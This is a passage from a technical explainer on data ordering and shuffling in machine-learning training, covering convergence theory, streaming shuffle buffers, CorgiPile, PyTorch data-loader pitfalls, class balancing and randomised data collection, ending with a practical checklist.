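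A developer who knows the random order used in training can test a model for signs of that order, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did to trace where a model came from. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they don't know the order.

### Jumps in the training loss

The training loss often drops sharply at the start of each epoch, then rises slowly until the next epoch. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, reproduced this pattern with two small versions of BERT, an early language model. The pattern appeared when they reshuffled the data for every epoch. It nearly vanished when they kept the order fixed, and disappeared when they drew every batch at random from the whole data set, so an example could come up again at any time.

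The pattern occurs when the examples are reshuffled every epoch, so it does not show that the model has learned a fixed order. With reshuffling, the examples at the start of an epoch last appeared half an epoch earlier on average, and those at the end one and a half epochs earlier, so the model has had less time to forget the ones at the start. With a fixed order, every example reappears after exactly one epoch. Liu and Ma also found that the pattern was stronger in larger models and depended on the settings of Adam, the optimiser they used. Plotting software can create a similar jump if it shows a running average of the loss that resets every epoch.

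One can test whether a low loss depends on a fixed order by saving the weights and continuing training from them twice, once in the old order and once in a new one. If the loss is higher only in the new order, the earlier loss was low partly because of the repeated cycle, as in the experiment with news articles. The comparison should cover a full epoch because some examples return sooner in a new order and others return later.

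### Repeating the training run

Detecting the effect of data order on the weights requires retraining the model. The runs should differ only in data order, with the same starting weights, data and settings. A pair of identical runs shows how much variation comes from the hardware. A second set of runs should keep the batches intact and shuffle only their sequence, to separate the effect of step order from that of batch composition.

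The permutation formula works here too. If a special order has no effect, its result is equally likely to take any place among the results of $m$ random orders. To reach a p-value of 0.05, it has to beat at least 19 of them. Training a large model that many times takes a lot of compute, but for some purposes it can be enough to repeat only the end of training. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest retraining copies of a model on a reshuffled version of the last 1–10% of its data. If a text is unusually probable under the original compared with the copies, it probably came from the original or a closely related model. This test can work with a few hundred tokens of text.

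Comparing gradients is cheaper than comparing finished models, but with few reshuffled epochs the share due to order looks too large, as it did for modular addition. If the true share is $q$, and the random parts of the $k$ reshuffled epochs are unrelated, the measured share is about

$$1 - \frac{(1-q)^2}{(1-q) + q/k}.$$

When the true share is 50%, the estimate is 62.5% after three reshuffled epochs and 51.6% after 30. More epochs therefore remove most of the error, but one can tell whether the order changed what the network learned only by examining the finished models.

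The table lists the test most likely to expose each route.

| Route | Test | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier examples or labels | Same examples in new orders | Accuracy falls when the pattern breaks |
| Layers that mix the examples of a batch | Same examples in random batches and one at a time | Predictions depend on the other examples |
| Experts that choose their tokens | Replace a later token | Earlier outputs change |
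| Wrong answers from other sources | Wrong answers from the same source | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Drift in recordings | Held-out blocks, invented labels, recordings from before the event | Accuracy depends on the time of recording |
| File names, patient numbers, counts, answer positions | Order-only baseline | The baseline beats the base rate |
| Succession of weight updates | Repeated training with only the order changed | Results differ more than between identical runs |
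| Benchmark file in the training data | Published order against shuffled orders | The published order is unusually probable, but not for a clean control model |

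## How should data be shuffled and sampled, and where does shuffling fail?

Good shuffling prevents several of the problems that these tests detect, and it usually takes much less compute than repeating a training run. Training software can draw examples at random in three ways. Sampling with replacement picks each example independently from the whole data set, so the same one can come up twice in a row. With a single shuffle, the software randomizes the order once and reuses it in every epoch. Random reshuffling draws a new order for each epoch.

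Sampling with replacement is the easiest to analyse, but it leaves out many examples in each epoch. In $n$ draws from $n$ examples, the probability that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37% when $n$ is large. Both kinds of shuffle use every example exactly once per epoch. If the weights stayed fixed during an epoch, the gradients would add up to exactly $n$ times the dataset average, with no sampling error. The remaining error arises because the weights move within the epoch, through the Hessian terms that make the order of two steps matter.

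### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gürbüzbalaban, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2015) gave the first proof that reshuffling can be faster than sampling with replacement. They assumed that the individual losses are smooth and that the total loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and so has a single minimum. The step size has to shrink like $1/k^s$ over the epochs $k$, for some $s$ between ½ and 1. With the weights averaged over many epochs, the excess loss then falls like $1/k^{2s}$, which is close to $1/k^2$ when $s$ is near 1. Sampling with replacement generally can't beat $1/k$. In the long run, ten times as many epochs therefore cut the excess loss almost a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

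Mishchenko, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Random Reshuffling*, found bounds that hold after any number of epochs and also cover a single shuffle. Suppose the loss on every example is strongly convex. Let $\mu$ be the smallest curvature, $\kappa$ the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and $\sigma^2$ the average squared gradient of a single example at the best weights. With a well-chosen step size, sampling noise contributes roughly the following to the squared distance from the best weights after $K$ epochs, ignoring logarithms:

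$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2 nK} \;\text{ with replacement}, \qquad \frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2 nK^2} \;\text{ with either kind of shuffle}.$$

The second bound is smaller once the number of epochs exceeds $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 10, it is ten times smaller after 100 epochs. For a non-random order, such as the order of the file, the bound on the noise is $n$ times larger than for shuffling. In experiments with a simple classifier on three data sets, the two kinds of shuffle converged almost identically, while a non-random order did far worse. Mishchenko and colleagues also sampled 500,000 random orders of one data set and concluded that the chance of drawing a bad one seems negligible.

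When the losses are convex but may be flat in some directions, earlier theorems covered only tiny step sizes. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization*, removed this restriction. For a constant step size $\eta$ up to $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature, the worst-case excess loss is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta nK} + \eta\sigma^2 \;\text{ with replacement}, \qquad \frac{D^2}{\eta nK} + \min(1,\, \eta nL)\,\eta\sigma^2 \;\text{ with reshuffling},$$

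where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The second expression is never larger than the first, but it is smaller only if $\eta$ is below $1/(nL)$. ImageNet in batches of 256 has about 5,000 batches. If we treat each batch as one example, the step size would have to be less than a five-thousandth of $1/L$. Practical step sizes are usually much larger, and there the two expressions are equal. The theorem therefore shows that reshuffling is safe at practical step sizes, but it doesn't explain why it often works better. It is also a worst-case result, and sampling with replacement can win on a particular problem. Liu discusses an example by De Sa with only four losses, where sampling with replacement eventually reaches the minimum exactly and reshuffling never does.

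The theory is weaker for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Mishchenko and colleagues showed that reshuffling needs fewer gradient calculations to reach a point with a gradient of size $\varepsilon$ if $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ is at most $\sigma$, where $n$ is the number of batches and $\sigma$ is the spread of the individual gradients. With 5,000 batches, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about a seventieth of that spread. Experiments are a better guide. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) found that a single shuffle converged about as well as reshuffling for both linear classifiers and image networks.

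All these results concern how quickly the loss falls, not which cues a model learns. A single shuffle gives each example the same neighbours in every epoch, and repeated neighbours damaged recall in Prato and colleagues' experiment with pairs of articles. Reshuffling every epoch is therefore the safer default when it adds little overhead. Training may be faster in some cases with an order chosen by GraB or a curriculum, but such orders are not random and need checking. When a language model is trained for only one epoch, shuffling once and reshuffling every epoch are the same.

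### Data too large to shuffle

If the data fit in memory, a program can shuffle a list of row numbers and fetch the rows in that order. On a disk, fetching single examples at random takes much longer than reading straight through. Xu and colleagues needed about 8.5 hours to shuffle the 150 gigabytes of ImageNet once and store the result, and the shuffled copy doubled the disk space used. Text collections can be far larger. Hugging Face's *Stream*, a guide to reading data over a network without downloading it first, uses a 45-terabyte collection as its example.

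The usual compromise is to shuffle in two stages. The data are split into many files, called shards, which the software reads in random order. It loads examples into a fixed-size buffer, draws one at random for training, and replaces it with the next example from the stream. The guide describes a data set of a million examples with a buffer of 10,000.

This works well if the examples are already fairly mixed. Suppose instead that the million examples are images sorted into 1,000 classes of 1,000 each, and that they arrive in that order. At every step, an image in the buffer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving. The probability that it is still there after $t$ steps is

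$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^t \approx e^{-t/10{,}000},$$

which is 5% for $t = 30{,}000$. About 95% of the draws therefore come from the latest 30,000 images, or 30 of the 1,000 classes. Two draws in a row have the same class about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% after a full shuffle. Somebody who knows only how far the stream has advanced, and always names the commonest class at that point, is right about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. The buffer has left a strong order cue. Hugging Face sets the buffer to 1,000 by default, which would narrow the range to about three classes.

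Shuffling the shards doesn't help much here if each shard contains a single class. It changes which 30 classes appear together, but not how many. Smaller shards help much more. If the same images are in shards of 100, the latest 30,000 images come from 300 random shards, which contain about 260 different classes. Hugging Face provides a function that splits shards further, with an example that turns 4 shards into 3,600.

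### Random blocks in a buffer

Xu and colleagues designed CorgiPile for data that is sorted or otherwise clustered. It treats the data as small blocks of neighbouring examples, fills a buffer with randomly chosen blocks, shuffles all the examples in it, and trains on them before refilling the buffer. With blocks of about 10 megabytes, reading them in random order is nearly as fast as reading them in sequence.

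CorgiPile was tested on data sorted by label, the worst case. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network trained without shuffling ended with an accuracy close to 0%. With CorgiPile, it ended about as accurate as after a full shuffle and got there 1.5 times faster, mainly because it avoided the full shuffle's 8.5 hours of preparation. Each CorgiPile epoch took about 15% longer than one that read the data in its stored order. A team that trains many models on the same shuffled copy would save less time, since it would need the full shuffle only once.

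The ordinary buffer did badly in these tests even though it held a tenth of the data. On reviews with five possible ratings, accuracy was about 20% without shuffling, the same as guessing, and about 40% with the buffer. On CIFAR-10, the buffer left accuracy more than 50 points below a full shuffle. This is because a buffer with a tenth of the data takes 95% of its draws from the most recently read 30% of the file, as in the calculation for the million images, so the network trains mostly on three of the ten classes at a time. CorgiPile came close to a full shuffle on both data sets.

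Shuffling blocks through a buffer works less well when the examples within each block are alike. For strongly convex losses, Xu and colleagues proved an error bound whose leading term is proportional to $(1-\alpha)h$, where $\alpha$ is roughly the share of the blocks that fit in the buffer and $h$ measures how clustered the blocks are. The value of $h$ ranges from 1 for well-mixed data up to $b$ for blocks of $b$ identical examples. Larger buffers and smaller blocks both reduce this term. *Corgi^2* (2023) adds a low-overhead preparatory step that mixes some blocks at a time in a buffer and writes them out as new blocks, which should reduce $h$ before training starts.

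### Faults in data loaders

A sound shuffling method can still fail in the software that delivers the data. The warnings and default settings in PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* documentation (2025) point to several ways this can happen with a widely used data loader. The simplest is that the loader doesn't shuffle unless the user turns shuffling on.

When training runs on several GPUs, a "distributed sampler" gives each one part of the data. The training program must pass the sampler the number of each new epoch. Otherwise, the sampler repeats the same shuffled order every epoch. The fault is easy to miss because training still appears to work. One possible sign is that the loss doesn't show the jump Liu and Ma observed at the start of each reshuffled epoch.

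The loader can also run several worker processes, each of which prepares batches. Two faults are possible here:

- Workers may share a random seed. In older versions of PyTorch, they all inherited the same state of NumPy, a library that many programs use for random numbers. Four workers would then apply the same series of random crops or the same noise to four batches in a row. This mainly reduces variety, but a network that learns to remove noise could learn the repeated noise pattern instead. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data._utils.worker* now gives NumPy a different seed in each worker, although the documentation still warns about other libraries.
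- Workers that read a stream may each read all of it. In PyTorch's example, two workers turn the stream 3, 4, 5, 6 into 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6. Every second item is then a copy of the one before it.

A setting that returns batches as soon as they are ready can save time, but according to PyTorch, it may skew imbalanced data. For example, short recordings load faster than long ones, so a class with short recordings could tend to arrive early.

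Developers often group texts of similar length to avoid padding short ones. The sample code in PyTorch's documentation sorts all the texts by length and returns the batches from shortest to longest. The code is meant to show how to write a sampler, but anyone who copies it unchanged gets the same order in every epoch. If complaints tend to be longer than praise, the late batches will be mostly complaints. A better method is to shuffle all the texts, split them into pools of perhaps 50 batches, sort by length only within each pool, and then shuffle the batches. Texts in a batch will still have similar lengths, so it's worth checking how well length alone predicts the label.

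Restarting a run can repeat data. Suppose a run that should read its data once crashes after 60% of the steps. If the program restores the weights but starts the data from the beginning, the remaining steps cover the first 40% of the data again, and the last 40% never appears. Even in a well-shuffled file, this wastes data and encourages memorisation, and if the file is sorted by source or date, it also changes what the model learns about. To avoid this, the program should save its position in the data and the state of its random number generators along with the weights.

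### Balancing classes and groups

If only 1% of 10,000 patients are ill, most batches contain very few ill patients. Class-balanced sampling fixes this by drawing rare classes more often. Suppose each draw is equally likely to be an ill or a healthy patient. In an epoch of 10,000 draws with replacement, each of the 100 ill patients appears about 50 times on average, and about 60% of the healthy ones don't appear at all. A network may therefore memorise the ill patients. It also learns that half of all patients are ill. Dividing the predicted odds of illness by 99 can correct for this, which turns a prediction of 50% into 1% and one of 90% into about 8%.

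Balancing labels on average is safer than enforcing an exact quota in every batch. With independent draws, the other labels in a batch don't help predict the next one. An exact quota brings back the counting cue that helped the foragers, and it let Hajaj and Gillies' network classify difficult images by elimination.

Balancing groups as well as classes can weaken a shortcut. If 90% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and only 10% of those from another do, a model can be right 90% of the time just by recognising the hospital. This no longer helps if the sampler draws equally many ill and healthy patients from each hospital. Balancing again causes repetition, since each healthy patient from the first hospital appears nine times as often as each ill one. If that hospital sent no healthy patients, no choice of weights can separate the hospital from the disease.

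The way software combines groups of examples can also add a cue. Hugging Face's function for mixing data sets takes examples from each in turn unless the user sets probabilities. If one data set contains complaints and the other praise, the labels alternate as food and poison did for the foragers. Setting probabilities makes the function choose the source of each example at random. Nussbaum and colleagues filled each batch from one group, which stops an embedding model from rejecting wrong answers by their source. In a network with batch normalisation, however, this would also give each batch statistics that identify the group.

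### Keeping a record of the order

A record of the data order lets people investigate a model long after training in ways that the final weights alone don't allow. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published enough information for outsiders to work out which texts their models were trained on at each step. Pythia models of different sizes also share the same order, so order doesn't confound comparisons between sizes. Kuditipudi and colleagues needed such records to trace modified copies of Pythia and OLMo models. When two saved versions of a model behave differently, researchers can also look up the texts it was trained on between them.

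Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce the data order, since the order can also depend on the number of workers, the list of shards and the software version. If batches arrive as soon as they are ready, it also depends on how fast each worker ran. Logging the identifiers of the examples in every batch is safer. For the standard ImageNet run of 450,000 steps with 256 images each, the log takes less than half a gigabyte at four bytes per identifier.

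### Randomising the collection

None of these methods can remove a cue that is already in the recordings, such as the time-related patterns in the gas and EEG data. Researchers have to prevent it during data collection, when they decide what to record next.

In this example, an experimenter uses the useless sensor, whose reading climbs by 0.1 units a minute, to make 20 one-minute recordings, ten of class A and ten of class B. The table shows the gap that drift alone creates between the average readings of the two classes. For random orders, the gap averages zero, so the table gives its standard deviation.

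| Order of recording | Gap caused by drift |
|---|---|
| Ten A, then ten B | 1.0 |
| Completely random | 0.26 |
| A and B in strict alternation | 0.1 |
| One A and one B in every pair, in random order | 0.03 |

When there are few recordings, a completely random order can leave a fairly large gap by chance. Alternation handles a steady climb better, but it fails if something else in the laboratory follows the same rhythm, and a person or an animal can learn to expect it. Random order within pairs gives the smallest gap, but the first recording of a pair determines which kind comes second. This matters if the subject can anticipate the second recording or if one gas leaves a residue that affects the next reading. In those cases, a completely random order with many more recordings is better.

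When it isn't practical to switch classes every minute, a reasonable compromise is to use many short blocks in random order, with each class returning several times and on different days. For the same reason, every instrument, room and operator should handle every class. Hospitals can't assign diseases at random, but a study can collect ill and healthy patients from every hospital and scanner.

### Checklist

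- Randomise the order of collection, and record the time, instrument and operator for every example.
- Before training, check how well position, time, source and length predict the label.
- Reshuffle every epoch if the data fit in memory. Otherwise, shuffle once on disk or use many small random blocks with a large buffer.
- Print the labels and identifiers of the first few hundred examples in two epochs, as the model receives them. Look for runs, duplicates and a repeated order.
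- Balance classes by independent draws instead of exact quotas, and correct the predicted probabilities afterwards.
- Save the position in the data with the weights, and test a restart before a long run.
- Log the identifiers of the examples in every batch.
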